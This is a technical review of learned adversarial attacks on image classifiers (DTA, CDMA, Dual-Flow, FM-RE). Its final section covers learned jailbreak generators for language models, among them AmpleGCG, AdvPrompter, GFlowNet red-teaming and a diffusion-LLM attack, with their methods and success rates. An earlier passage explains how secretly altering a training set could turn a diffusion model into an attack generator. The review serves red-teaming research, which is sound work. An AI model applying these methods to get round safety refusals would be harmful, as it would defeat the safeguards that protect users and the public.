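- An affine coupling layer divides the channels into two halves, u₁ and u₂, and changes only the second half.

The coupling layer does most of the work. Its output is

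v₁ = u₁ and v₂ = u₂ · exp(s(u₁, c)) + t(u₁, c),

where s and t are the outputs of small neural networks and c holds the VGG-19 features. To run the layer backwards, one reads off u₁ = v₁, computes s and t again, subtracts t from v₂ and divides by exp(s). The networks that compute s and t can therefore be as complicated as one likes, because nobody has to invert them. The layer stretches each number in u₂ by exp(s), so the logarithm of its total stretching is simply the sum of the values in s.

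A squeeze layer before each group of K steps turns every 2-by-2 block of pixels into extra channels at one position. After each group except the last, a split layer sets aside half the channels, so that later steps have less to process. With L groups, the flow has K · L steps. Liu and colleagues used 4 steps for CIFAR-10 and house numbers and 40 for ImageNet.

### The likelihood of one pixel

The flow learns by minimising the negative log-likelihood of the stored adversarial examples:

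−log p(x′ | x) = −log p(z) − log |det ∂z/∂x′|, where z = f⁻¹(x′; c(x)).

Suppose, for example, that a pixel's clean value is 100 and the attack on the surrogate changed it to 108. For this image, the flow computes x′ = 106 + s·z, where z is standard normal noise and s is the stretching factor. Running the flow backwards from x′ = 108 gives z = (108 − 106)/s, and the density of x′ is the density of z divided by s.

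| Stretching factor s | Code z | Density of z | Density of x′ = 108 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 2.92 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.242 | 0.121 | 2.11 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.352 | 0.088 | 2.43 |

If s is too small, the value 108 requires an unlikely code, and if s is too large, the flow spreads its probability over values that never occur. The best s here is 2, the distance between 108 and the centre of the distribution. A real flow fits all the pixels at once, with a different centre and stretching for each picture. The logarithms of the stretching in successive layers add up.

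### The squared-error step

A high likelihood doesn't guarantee that every random draw of z gives a picture close to the original. After each likelihood update, Liu and colleagues therefore draw new noise z from the standard normal distribution, generate a picture for each x in the batch, and adjust the flow to reduce the squared error between each picture and the stored x′. They alternate the two updates because the two losses can pull the weights in opposite directions.

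The single-pixel example shows why. Suppose the surrogate attack changes the pixel to 104 half the time and to 108 the other half. The likelihood is highest with a centre of 106 and a stretching factor of 2, which matches the spread of the examples. The average squared error between a random output and a random stored value is then 4 + 4 = 8. Lowering the factor towards zero reduces the error towards 4, but then every output is close to 106, the average of two successful attacks, which may itself fail. The likelihood updates counteract this, because a flow that always outputs values near 106 gives 104 and 108 almost no probability.

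### Imitation instead of a classifier's loss

Unlike ATN, GAP and LTP, DTA trains its generator without any classifier's gradients. The flow learns from successful adversarial examples, and its training doesn't test whether its own outputs succeed. The attacker uses the surrogates' gradients only to collect those examples and never uses the target model's gradients.

This makes collecting the examples independent of training the flow. An attacker could add examples from a slow search, from an attack that uses only queries, or from someone else's collection, and could train the flow without loading any surrogate except the VGG-19 that supplies the features. The drawback is that likelihood and squared error measure how closely the output resembles the collected examples, not whether it fools a classifier. An error of two intensity levels counts the same whether or not it moves the picture back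 across the decision boundary. The flow is also limited by the attack it imitates, whereas a generator trained on a classifier's loss could in principle find stronger perturbations than that attack did.

### How well the flow fits

If the flow fitted its training examples perfectly, their codes would follow the standard normal distribution. Liu and colleagues found that the codes have a different mean and spread, which is why DTA estimates μ and σ again after training. This correction makes a large difference to attack success rates, which the table gives for both ways of drawing z.

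| Dataset | Budget | Standard normal | Re-estimated mean and spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 13.92% | 73.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 31.33% | 80.49% |
| House numbers | 8 | 18.64% | 55.36% |
| House numbers | 16 | 48.76% | 84.11% |
| ImageNet | 8 | 17.83% | 44.21% |
| ImageNet | 16 | 40.19% | 71.68% |

These are best-of-N rates, apparently with up to 500 attempts per picture. Even so, the uncorrected flow failed on 86% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a budget of 8. Its 17.83% success rate on ImageNet is no better than the rate Naseer and colleagues measured for a single attempt with plain random noise, though they used other classifiers and a budget of 10.

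In high dimensions, a small misfit is enough to cause such a failure. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so its code also has 3,072 numbers. A standard normal sample with that many numbers almost always has a length close to √3,072 ≈ 55.4, give or take 0.7. If the training codes had a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1, their typical length would be 49.9. Nearly every standard normal sample would then lie far outside the region of the training codes, although each of its numbers would look normal individually. Under the same assumption, the KL divergence between the two distributions would be about 32 nats, which is far too large for the bound that Rajput and Subramanyam use to guarantee anything.

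Liu and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little training data. But with too little data, the codes of the training examples would usually look standard normal and only those of new examples would not. Here the training examples themselves have the wrong codes. Drawing z with mean μ and standard deviation σ is equivalent to adding a layer to the flow that shifts and scales the noise. That layer raises the likelihood of the training examples, and the flow's Actnorm layers could have learned something very similar. Training therefore seems to have stopped well short of the best fit, after at most 10,000 updates. The squared-error step can't be the whole explanation, because the shift also occurred without it.

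The result also shows that squared error is a poor measure of whether an attack works. During training, that step uses standard normal noise and pulls the outputs towards known adversarial examples, but outputs from the same noise rarely fool the target.

### The other ablations

The squared-error step still helps. Against a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, removing it lowered the success rate from 74.75% to 62.31% at a budget of 8 and from 88.67% to 81.79% at a budget of 16. The average number of queries was higher with the step than without it, at 15.41 compared with 11.69 for the smaller budget, although Liu and colleagues say that the step improves this number too. Presumably the extra successes came on difficult pictures, which need more queries.

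The smaller of these differences deserves caution because the two ablations list different success rates, 88.67% and 80.49%, for what appears to be the same complete method, target and budget of 16. This eight-point gap is larger than the seven points that the squared-error step added at this budget.

The depth of the flow hardly affected the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10, which stayed between 81.4% and 82.0% as Liu and colleagues varied the number of groups from one to four and the number of steps per group from two to eight. They attribute this to the simplicity of the images. Alternatively, a deeper flow may fit the adversarial distribution no better after such short training, or it may fit better without making the attack more successful. Likelihoods for flows of different depths would show whether the fit improved, but Liu and colleagues report only success rates and queries in their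 ablations.

Finally, Liu and colleagues put the generator from GAP into the same pipeline on ImageNet with a budget of 16. It was clearly less successful than DTA's flow, and further queries hardly helped it, whereas DTA's success rate kept rising. This is weak evidence against GANs in general. GAP's original image-dependent generator has no random input, so it always returns the same output for the same picture, and a second query is useless unless someone adds noise. Poursaeed and colleagues had good results with the same type of generator when they trained it through a classifier's loss. The difference suggests that a deterministic network learns much less from stored examples than from a classifier's gradients, as one would expect if it averages over several possible solutions.

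### Diffusion models trained on solved examples

Two months before DTA, its first two authors and other colleagues published the same idea with a diffusion model. Their paper, *Boosting Black-box Attack to Deep Neural Networks with Conditional Diffusion Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), introduced an attack called CDMA, which also starts from stored pairs of clean and adversarial pictures. The diffusion model receives the clean picture at every step, both when it learns to remove noise from the adversarial picture and when it generates a new one from pure noise. CDMA then clips the result in the same way as DTA.

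CDMA was more successful than DTA on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 16, it fooled four classifiers on 99.5% to 99.7% of pictures, with an average of 1.6 to 5.3 queries. This doesn't prove that diffusion models suit the task better than flows, because the two attacks also differ in their inputs and training data. CDMA receives the clean picture itself instead of VGG-19 features, and its training examples came from three surrogates, while DTA's CIFAR-10 examples came from one. Three of CDMA's four targets were also larger versions of its surrogates.

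CDMA saves queries but needs more computation, because it takes 2,000 denoising steps, each a pass through the network, to produce one candidate. If that network is as large as the classifier, a candidate takes 2,000 of the units used earlier to count training computation, while a ten-step iterative attack on a surrogate takes 30. DTA needs one pass through VGG-19 and one through the flow. CDMA's long process may also help its examples remain effective after NRP, a defence that tries to remove perturbations. They still succeeded 77.0% of the time after NRP, compared with 44.5% for the best of nine other attacks.

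In *Deceptive Diffusion*, Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024) generated adversarial pictures from a label alone, without a clean picture as input. They attacked 60,000 handwritten digits with PGD and trained a diffusion model on the 51,918 successful results, each paired with its original label. They then generated 100 pictures of each digit, and the classifier gave 93.6% of them a label other than the one requested. The classifier gave the requested label to 99.5% of the pictures from an identical model trained on clean digits, so the errors didn't come from poor drawing.

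The experiment also gives direct evidence that a generator learns which wrong labels the attack behind its training examples tends to produce. Beerens and colleagues did not give the model these labels during training. Yet for each digit, how often each wrong label occurred among the generated pictures correlated with how often it occurred among the PGD examples, with coefficients between 0.79 and 0.98. When they replaced part of a clean training set with adversarial pictures, the share of misclassified outputs rose roughly in proportion to the share replaced. Someone who secretly alters part of a training set could therefore turn another person's diffusion model into a source of adversarial examples.

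### Flows trained through a classifier again

Later work still moved pictures gradually from one distribution to another, but mostly stopped relying on imitation. *Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), for example, trains through a surrogate's loss. It first uses Stable Diffusion to move a clean picture a quarter of the way towards noise in six steps. A second version of the model, with a small set of added trained weights, then takes six steps back towards a picture that the surrogate assigns to a chosen class. At every step back, training extrapolates to the final picture, clips it to the budget and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of that class. One model covers all the target classes used in training.

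With Inception v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, *Dual-Flow* succeeded in 74.0% of targeted attacks on six other ordinary networks, compared with 52.8% for the best earlier generator that handles several classes. It did slightly worse on the surrogate, at 90.1% compared with 96.0%. On two networks trained with adversarial examples, it reached 54.5% and 55.6%, more than twice the earlier generator's rates.

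Chen and colleagues also tested whether the path should be random. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the deterministic version averaged 70.8% on unseen networks, while four versions trained with added noise reached between 14.9% and 46.0%. In DTA, randomness gives the attacker a new candidate for each query. *Dual-Flow* produces only one result per picture and target class. That result is much more likely to work the first time, but producing it takes at least twelve passes through a large model.

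*Constraint-Aware Flow Matching via Randomized Exploration* (Huan, Boerma and colleagues, 2025) trains a flow matching model without needing solved examples or a surrogate. Flow matching trains a network to predict the velocity at which a point should move from random noise x₀ to a training picture x₁. The simplest path is the straight line (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, along which the velocity is always x₁ − x₀. The trained network generates a picture by moving noise along its predicted velocities in many small steps. Unlike a normalizing flow such as Glow, it doesn't need layers designed to be invertible.

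Their method, FM-RE, adds a condition on the final picture, here that the target model misclassifies it. A hard-label query shows only whether the condition holds, so the gradient of its result is zero almost everywhere. Huan and colleagues therefore add random changes to the velocity in the last part of the path. The probability of misclassification then changes smoothly with the network's weights, and training makes the random changes that led to a misclassification more likely. The attack starts the path from a clean picture with a little noise added, so the result should keep the clean picture's true class.

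FM-RE reduced a digit classifier's accuracy from 99.1% to 18.7% and a CIFAR-10 classifier's from 95.3% to 28.2%. If no wrong answer became right, the attack fooled the classifiers on about 81% and 70% of the pictures they had classified correctly. Some of these successes don't count under the usual definition, because the method doesn't strictly limit how much each pixel changes and turned a few digits into others, such as a 1 into a 7. Training took about 12 hours for the digits and 34 hours for CIFAR-10, and every simulated path required a query to the target. DTA's flow can be reused against several targets, whereas FM-RE learns the weaknesses of the one it queried.

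Many other diffusion-based attacks don't learn a map from clean to adversarial inputs. Two common approaches, described in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), are to mix PGD perturbations into the generated picture or to steer the sampling with a classifier's gradients. In *TAIGen*, Roy, Jain and colleagues (2025) use an existing diffusion model without attack-specific training and perturb the picture during only 3 to 20 sampling steps, which makes their attack about ten times as fast as earlier diffusion attacks. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (November 2026) returned to querying the target separately for each picture, with 360 queries per picture in one comparison.

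## How DTA performed and what its comparisons leave open

With at most 100 queries per picture, DTA succeeded on more pictures than any of six rival attacks in all 18 tests that Liu and colleagues ran. With 500 queries, it came first in only 11. DTA was also trained on examples from surrogate models, an advantage its rivals lacked. The experiments don't show how much of its lead came from the flow and how much from the surrogates.

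### From 100 to 500 queries

The 18 tests combine three datasets (CIFAR-10, house numbers and ImageNet), three target models and perturbation budgets of 8 and 16. The targets are VGG-16 and two smaller convolutional networks designed for phones, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2. An attack failed if it had not changed the target's prediction within the query limit, and Liu and colleagues repeated each test with limits of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500.

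DTA's six rivals are RayS, Sign-OPT, Bandits and three newer hard-label attacks, Tangent Attack, Triangle Attack and CGBA, which use the geometry of the decision boundary to choose their queries. Liu and colleagues describe all six as hard-label attacks, but Bandits as published needs the target model's scores, and they don't mention changing it. If Bandits did receive scores, it got more information from each query than DTA did.

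The table gives success rates against VGG-16 with a budget of 8, for limits of 100 and 500 queries.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 100 | CIFAR-10, 500 | House numbers, 100 | House numbers, 500 | ImageNet, 100 | ImageNet, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTA | 69.35% | 73.57% | 47.62% | 55.36% | 24.86% | 44.21% |
| Bandits | 18.26% | 25.48% | 11.22% | 32.19% | 21.35% | 48.28% |
| RayS | 7.45% | 37.97% | 9.77% | 51.50% | 13.18% | 48.25% |
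| Triangle Attack | 3.70% | 5.18% | 4.30% | 5.05% | 23.70% | 28.47% |
| CGBA | 2.11% | 7.64% | 5.21% | 19.09% | 5.89% | 22.16% |
| Tangent Attack | 3.04% | 4.95% | 1.35% | 1.88% | 4.63% | 5.61% |
| Sign-OPT | no result | 3.74% | no result | 1.30% | no result | 4.77% |

At 100 queries, DTA has a very large lead on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it leads Triangle Attack by only about one percentage point. With at most 1,000 test images, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

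Several competing attacks did badly because they are designed for much longer searches. Tangent Attack and CGBA, for example, start with a large change that already fools the target and then gradually shrink it. After 100 queries, the change is usually still larger than the allowed size. The comparison is fair for an attacker limited to 100 queries, but it shows little about how strong these attacks are with more.

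RayS improves the most as the query limit rises. On ImageNet, it has overtaken DTA at 300 queries, with 35.53% against 33.06%. On CIFAR-10 with the larger perturbation budget of 16, DTA is far ahead of RayS at 100 queries (75.32% against 21.17% on VGG-16) but almost level with it at 500 (80.59% against 80.32%).

The widest reversal in the paper is probably an error. Against MobileNetV2 on ImageNet with a budget of 8, RayS's success rate rises from 20.14% to 61.35% as the query limit increases, while DTA's rises from 29.77% to 49.82%. Someone seems to have copied the RayS row from one budget to another, because its average query counts are identical for budgets of 8 and 16 at all five limits. Three of the five success rates also match, and the other two differ by exactly ten points.

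The ShuffleNetV2 results on ImageNet are also odd. At 500 queries, RayS succeeds on 69.61% of images with a budget of 8 but only 61.50% with a budget of 16, although the larger budget allows every change the smaller one does. I would therefore give more weight to the general pattern, which also appears on VGG-16 and on house numbers, than to any single ImageNet figure.

### Why more samples stop helping

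DTA's samples for a given picture are independent of one another. If each has a probability p(x) of fooling the target on picture x, the share of pictures fooled within N queries is

the average over pictures of 1 − (1 − p(x))^N.

Pictures must differ greatly in how easily DTA's samples fool the target. DTA's success rate rises only from 69.35% after 100 queries to 73.57% after 500. If p(x) were the same for every picture, a rate of 69.35% after 100 queries would imply 99.7% after 500.

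Splitting the pictures into two groups is enough to reproduce the CIFAR-10 results for VGG-16. If each sample has a one-in-five chance of success on 68% of the pictures and a one-in-2,500 chance on the other 32%, the formula gives a success rate of 69.3% after 100 queries and 73.8% after 500. Under these assumptions, attacks that succeed within 100 queries take 5.8 queries on average, close to the measured 5.76. The real pictures surely don't fall into two neat groups, but most must be either fairly easy for DTA or almost impossible.

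DTA does not use failed samples to guide later ones, so if the flow has learned the wrong kind of change for an image, the five-hundredth sample is as likely to fail as the first. RayS, by contrast, starts its later queries from the best direction found so far. Between 100 and 500 queries on CIFAR-10, RayS succeeded on 33% of the images it had failed on until then, and DTA on 14%. RayS's success rate must also level off eventually, but it was still rising at 500 queries.

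An attacker with a few hundred queries could therefore try a few dozen samples from DTA and then switch to a search. Liu and colleagues did not test this combination.

### What the query counts leave out

The average and median query counts cover only successful attacks, so they are a poor measure of efficiency. On ImageNet with VGG-16, a budget of 8 and a limit of 500 queries, Tangent Attack averages 27.10 queries and DTA averages 44.46. Tangent Attack is more efficient by this measure, although it succeeded on only 5.61% of the images.

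Counting the failures changes DTA's figures considerably. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, a budget of 8 and a limit of 100, the reported average is 5.76 queries. But 30.65% of the pictures used up all 100 queries without success, so the average over all pictures is

0.6935 × 5.76 + 0.3065 × 100 ≈ 35 queries.

The same calculation for RayS gives 97 queries per picture. DTA still needs far fewer, but by a factor of about three rather than the eleven that the published averages suggest. DTA's advantage is larger per picture fooled, at about 50 queries against 1,300 for RayS.

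Raising the query limit from 100 to 500 reverses the order of DTA and RayS. DTA's average rises to 146 queries over all images, but it fools only 4.22% more of them. That is roughly 2,600 extra queries for each additional success, compared with about 990 for RayS.

The paper also reports that DTA needs only one query in most cases. This is true of successful attacks with a budget of 16 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the median is 1 query. With a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10, the median is between 3 and 5, so the first sample fooled VGG-16 on at most about 35% of the pictures. The estimate from the two-group model is about 14%.

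The statement that 88% of ShuffleNetV2 examples succeed within a handful of queries at a budget of 8 is similarly ambiguous. DTA fooled that network on only 79.05% of CIFAR-10 images even with 500 queries, so the 88% must be a share of the successful attacks.

DTA's average query counts on ImageNet are inconsistent with its success rates. For VGG-16 with a budget of 8, the success rate rises with each increase in the query limit, and any attack that succeeds only after the first 100 queries must have used at least 101. These minimum counts imply an average of at least 121 queries at the 500-query limit, but the paper lists 44.46. Random variation between runs could explain a small difference, but not one this large. Either the averages or the success rates must be wrong, or the runs differed in something besides the query limit.

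### Results on other models

To test transfer, Liu and colleagues made adversarial examples for each of eight CIFAR-10 classifiers and tested them on the other seven. They kept only examples that had fooled the first classifier within a budget of 16 and 500 queries. DTA's examples fooled the other classifiers 33.6% to 79.6% of the time, depending on the pair. The ranges were 8.7% to 52.9% for Triangle Attack, 11.6% to 52.0% for Bandits and 7.5% to 40.3% for RayS.

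DTA's advantage here is to be expected from its training. A query attack stops as soon as the target's prediction changes, so its examples often lie just past that model's decision boundary. The search does not favour changes that would fool another model. DTA's examples imitate an attack on a surrogate, and the attacker uses the first classifier only to select the ones that transfer to it. One of the eight classifiers, ResNet-50, was also the surrogate used to generate the CIFAR-10 training examples. A comparison with attacks designed for transfer would have been more informative.

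DTA, whose ImageNet training examples came from convolutional networks, was weaker against vision transformers. With a budget of 16, it fooled two versions of ViT on 29.93% and 34.35% of images within 100 queries, and Swin-B on 26.63%. Another 400 queries added only five to eight percentage points. The paper gives no results for other attacks on these models.

For hardened models, Liu and colleagues made examples on VGG-16 and showed them to four networks that had trained on adversarial examples. The networks' accuracy fell by 11 to 16 percentage points, for instance from 94.80% to 79.03% on one version of Inception v3. RayS lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points and Bandits by 3 to 9, while the other two rivals in this test did less damage. (The text of the paper attributes the figures for RayS to Bandits and vice versa.)

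The rival attacks had again searched for changes that fool VGG-16, with nothing to make those changes transfer to other networks. Attacks designed for transfer, including both the generator and the per-example attack that Naseer and colleagues tested in 2019, had done much better on similar networks years earlier. Those tests used Inception v3 as the surrogate, which is closely related to some of the targets, and the two sets of results use slightly different measures, fooling rate and fall in accuracy. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

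DTA's examples are also somewhat fragile when blurred or compressed. Liu and colleagues used DEEPSEC, a toolkit for evaluating attacks, to test examples made for ResNet-20, a small CIFAR-10 classifier. DTA fooled the classifier on 45.98% of pictures within 100 queries, more than any of the four other attacks tested. But its robustness score was 0.33 under blurring and 0.45 under image compression, while RayS, another attack, scored 0.52 and 0.63. This matters because many online services compress the pictures users upload.

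### Pictures from other datasets

The highest success rates in the paper come from pictures that were not in DTA's training data. Liu and colleagues applied the flow trained on ImageNet to four other collections: two editions of PASCAL VOC (everyday scenes with labelled objects), Places365 (photographs of places) and Caltech101 (pictures of single objects). Within 100 queries, DTA changed the predictions of four ImageNet classifiers on 84.1% to 94.4% of the pictures.

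These rates are higher than those on ImageNet itself, where DTA fooled the three main targets on 47% to 65% of pictures with a budget of 16 and the same query limit. This is probably because the test on unfamiliar pictures is easier, not because the flow works better on them. The test ignores the true labels and counts any changed prediction as a success, including a change from one wrong answer to another.

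Many of these pictures also have no clearly correct answer among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A photograph of a street may contain a car, a traffic light and a shop front, and the classifier may give all three similar probabilities. A small disturbance can then change which class ranks highest. With 100 attempts per picture, even a weak attack could often succeed. Naseer and colleagues' tests showed that random noise changes some predictions, so testing random noise on the new collections would have been especially useful.

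Liu and colleagues conclude that DTA is not sensitive to the label space of the classification task, but their experiment can't support this because all four targets were ImageNet classifiers with the same 1,000 classes as DTA's surrogates. The experiment shows that the flow can process other photographs, not that it can fool a classifier trained on other data. That is harder, and Zhang and colleagues tested it for their generator BIA. Liu and colleagues even write in their description of the method that the cross-dataset attack is "not applicable", apparently because they train a separate flow for the classifiers of each dataset.

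### Surrogates and the missing baselines

RayS starts each attack with no information about the target and gets it only through queries. DTA starts with a flow trained on successful attacks against one to three surrogates, all trained on the same dataset as the target. It also uses features from a VGG-19 trained on that dataset, which is closely related to VGG-16, one of the three targets. None of this requires querying the target, so it doesn't appear in the comparison.

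Using surrogates is legitimate, since an attacker can often download suitable ones. But the attacker could also use them without a flow, by running the attack that generated DTA's training examples directly on the new picture and sending the result to the target. For ImageNet, this means running MI-FGSM on three networks. Liu and colleagues don't report how often this succeeds, so we can't tell whether the flow is more or less effective than the attack it imitates.

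The transfer benchmark by Wang and colleagues allows a rough comparison. It lists success rates for a single adversarial example made on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16. DIM, a version of MI-FGSM that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, was available well before 2023.

| Target | MI-FGSM, one attempt | DIM, one attempt | Distribution transform attack, up to 100 attempts | Distribution transform attack, up to 500 attempts |
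|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57.9% | 71.0% | 64.97% | 78.84% |
| MobileNetV2 | 53.4% | 66.2% | 54.81% | 63.74% |
| ViT | 14.5% | 27.5% | 29.93% | 37.53% |
| Swin | 28.1% | 45.3% | 26.63% | 31.48% |

On every target except ViT, a single MI-FGSM example did nearly as well as 100 samples from the flow, or slightly better. DIM did better than 500 samples on two of the four targets. LTP, a learned map from 2021, also used one attempt and did better than all of these on both convolutional networks.

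The comparison is limited because the two papers used different images and possibly different sizes of ViT and Swin, and the benchmark's rates include errors the models would have made without an attack. However, Wang and colleagues used one surrogate, whereas DTA's training examples came from three, so the missing baseline could be stronger than the MI-FGSM column suggests.

Measuring direct transfer would have taken little compute. Ten steps on each of three networks for 1,000 test pictures comes to 30,000 forward and backward passes, a thirtieth of what the training examples for one budget required. The attacker could generate more candidates for each picture from different random starting points or random resizings, and so use the same 100 queries as DTA. If DTA still did better, its learned distribution would have added something that direct transfer lacks.

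The paper also doesn't compare DTA with random noise of the same size. Clipping may leave many pixels changed by the full 8 or 16, in a pattern that has little to do with adversarial examples. Some of DTA's successes could come from this general distortion, especially when the attacker can try hundreds of versions.

Distortion alone can't explain the success rates. Re-estimating the mean and spread of the flow's input noise raised them greatly with the same clipping and budget, so the flow's output also matters. Two further tests would separate these effects. One would send the target an equal number of random patterns that change every pixel by the full budget. The other would train the same flow to reproduce clean pictures, then clip its output and count how often that changes the target's prediction.

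## 2024 to 2026: learned distributions of adversarial text

Developers who test language models for safety can also either search for each adversarial input or learn to generate them. Here a clean input is a harmful request that the model correctly refuses, and an adversarial version is a text that gets the model to comply, often the same request with some words added. No per-pixel budget applies. Developers look for such texts before release so that they can fix the weaknesses, a practice they call red-teaming. A judge, usually another language model, reads each response and decides whether it is harmful, since there is no true class to compare the response with.

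### Why searching over text is slow

A pixel can change by any small amount, so gradient steps can gradually improve an adversarial image. Text consists of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, with nothing halfway between one token and another. With a list of 32,000 tokens, ten added tokens allow about 10⁴⁵ combinations. The gradient is only a rough guide to which replacements might help, because it describes the effect of tiny changes and replacing a token is not a tiny change. A search therefore has to run the model on many candidates to find out which ones lower the loss. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) reports that such a search took at least 20 minutes for a single text.

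The best-known search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), also minimises a loss that is a poor proxy for success. The loss is low when the model is likely to begin its response by agreeing. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found that the text with the lowest loss often fails, because the loss is averaged over the opening tokens and can be low even when the first token is likely to be a refusal. When they tested every candidate the search had considered, instead of only the one with the lowest loss, the success rate on 30 requests to Llama 2 7B rose from 20% to 77%, although this took more than a hundred thousand attempts per request.

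### Learning from solved cases

Liao and Sun trained a language model, AmpleGCG, on these successful texts, much as DTA trains its flow on adversarial images found by a gradient attack. Given a harmful request, AmpleGCG generates many candidate additions to it. With 200 samples per request, it succeeded on 99 of 100 test requests to Llama 2 7B and took about four seconds per request to generate the samples. When GCG searched separately for each request and submitted one text, it took 122 hours for the same 100 requests and succeeded on one.

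That comparison exaggerates the generator's lead, because Liao and Sun chose 56 of the 100 requests for the search's failure on them. A fairer comparison is with a fixed list of 257 texts, which took six hours to find by searching over several requests at once. Trying the whole list on each request succeeded 94% of the time, and the generator succeeded 99% of the time with the same number of attempts. Most of the success therefore came from trying many texts that work on many requests, and adapting them to the request added about five percentage points.

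The four seconds also exclude the time spent collecting the training examples. Liao and Sun got these by running separate searches on 445 requests, which would take about 540 hours at the speed they measured.

### Training against a model's loss

Paulus and colleagues trained their generator, AdvPrompter, on an objective instead of a stored collection. For a request x, an added text q and a compliant response y, the loss is essentially

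L = −log P_target(y | x, q) − λ · log P_ref(q | x).

The first term is low when the target is likely to give the response y. The second is low when an ordinary language model assigns q high probability as a continuation of x, and λ sets its weight. The second term serves as a perturbation budget by favouring natural text, since a simple filter can catch gibberish. Like the distance penalty in Baluja and Fischer's networks, it discourages large departures without forbidding them.

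Amos, who wrote the tutorial on amortised optimisation, also co-wrote the AdvPrompter paper, which presents its method as an example of the technique. The generator outputs discrete tokens, so gradients cannot simply be passed through its output. Training instead alternates between a short search, guided by the generator's own suggestions, and teaching the generator to reproduce what the search found. This requires the target's output probabilities but not its gradients.

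The results show how far a learned map's success rate can fall. The table compares AdvPrompter with AutoDAN, a search method that also aims for readable text. Paulus and colleagues ran AutoDAN's per-request searches only on the training requests.

| Target | AutoDAN, one text, training requests | AdvPrompter, one text, training requests | AdvPrompter, one text, new requests | AdvPrompter, best of ten, new requests |
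|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 92.7% | 56.7% | 33.4% | 87.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | 80.3% | 48.7% | 19.5% | 67.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.2% | 69.6% | 54.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20.9% | 8.0% | 1.0% | 7.7% |

On Vicuna 7B, replacing AutoDAN's search with AdvPrompter's generator lowers the attack success rate by 36 percentage points on the same requests, and moving to new requests lowers it by another 23. The first drop resembles an amortisation gap, although AdvPrompter also has the harder task of writing more natural text than AutoDAN. The second is overfitting. Ten attempts per request recover most of the loss, except on Llama 2, where a version of AdvPrompter with a better starting point succeeded on 12.5% of requests with one attempt and 46.1% with ten.

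Training a generator saves computation after far fewer attacks on text than on images. AdvPrompter took about 16 hours to train on two GPUs, after which it wrote a text in one or two seconds. At 20 minutes per search, the training used as much GPU time as about 50 searches, or about 100 if a search needs only one GPU. For images, a learned attack used less total computation than a ten-step attack only after around 100,000 images.

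### Sampling for diversity as well as success

A developer who wants to repair a model needs many different weaknesses, and a generator that maximises its success rate has no reason to find more than one. GFlowNets, short for generative flow networks, have a different goal. They learn to produce each text x with a probability proportional to its reward:

p(x) = R(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of R over all texts.

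If only two texts existed, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, a generator that maximises its average reward would always produce the first. A GFlowNet would produce the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. These generators write the whole request themselves instead of starting from a clean input, which suits a tester looking for weaknesses but not an attacker who wants an answer to one particular question.

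*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used a reward that combines the judge's score with how natural the text is. It reports the share of individual texts that succeed, which is easier to interpret than a best-of-N rate. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 98.5% on Gemma 2B, the model it was trained against, but failed every time on nine of ten other models because it had learned to write almost the same text each time. The GFlowNet with a second training stage reached 85.2% on Gemma 2B and between 22.9% and 77.2% on the other ten models.

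The second stage was essential because the GFlowNet alone succeeded only 11.6% of the time on Gemma 2B. Lee and colleagues collected the successful texts it had found during training and taught a fresh copy of the original language model to imitate them. This took about two hours, while the first stage took almost two days. The GFlowNet finds varied solutions, and the second stage uses likelihood training to learn their distribution without having to balance the two parts of the reward.

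Part of the difficulty is that the GFlowNet has to estimate Z, which nobody can compute, as it learns. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) removes Z by comparing texts in pairs. If p(x) = R(x)/Z holds for two texts, Z cancels and the ratio of their probabilities equals the ratio of their rewards. Together with changes that make training less sensitive to errors in the reward, this produced 134 distinct successful attacks in 1,024 attempts, compared with about 18 for the earlier GFlowNet. The success rates were almost the same, at 92.6% and 93.8%. Attacks counted as distinct if a program measuring similarity of meaning put them in different groups, so the counts depend on how strict that program is.

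Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, define diversity by an attack's style and the kind of harm it seeks. They sort texts into 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 kinds of harm and 11 styles, and train several generators that specialise in different styles. Their texts filled 96% to 98% of the cells, compared with 74% to 80% for a GFlowNet. But a cell counts as filled even if its best text fails. Dividing the total scores by the number of filled cells gives an average harmfulness of about 0.69 for their method and 0.70 for the GFlowNet on Llama 3.1 8B, with small differences in either direction on the other two targets. The method therefore improves breadth, on a measure that matches its own training objective.

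### Inferring the prompt from the response

Most language models write from left to right, so they can give the probability of a response to a known prompt but cannot easily work backwards. A diffusion language model starts with a masked or random text and fills in all of it over many steps. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) uses this to reverse the usual direction. If such a model has learned the joint distribution p(x, y) of prompts and responses, one can fix a harmful response y and sample prompts that would plausibly come before it:

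p(x | y) = p(x, y) / p(y)

The diffusion model needs no extra training for this attack and no access to the target. With 2,000 samples per request, the attack succeeded on all 100 test requests against three ordinary open models. Against three versions of Llama 3 8B with extra training or safeguards against attacks, its success rates were 98%, 100% and 88%, while GCG's were 20%, 8% and 1%, even though GCG searched on each target directly. Against GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the attack had a 53% success rate with 100 samples per request, compared with 4% for GCG texts made on another model.

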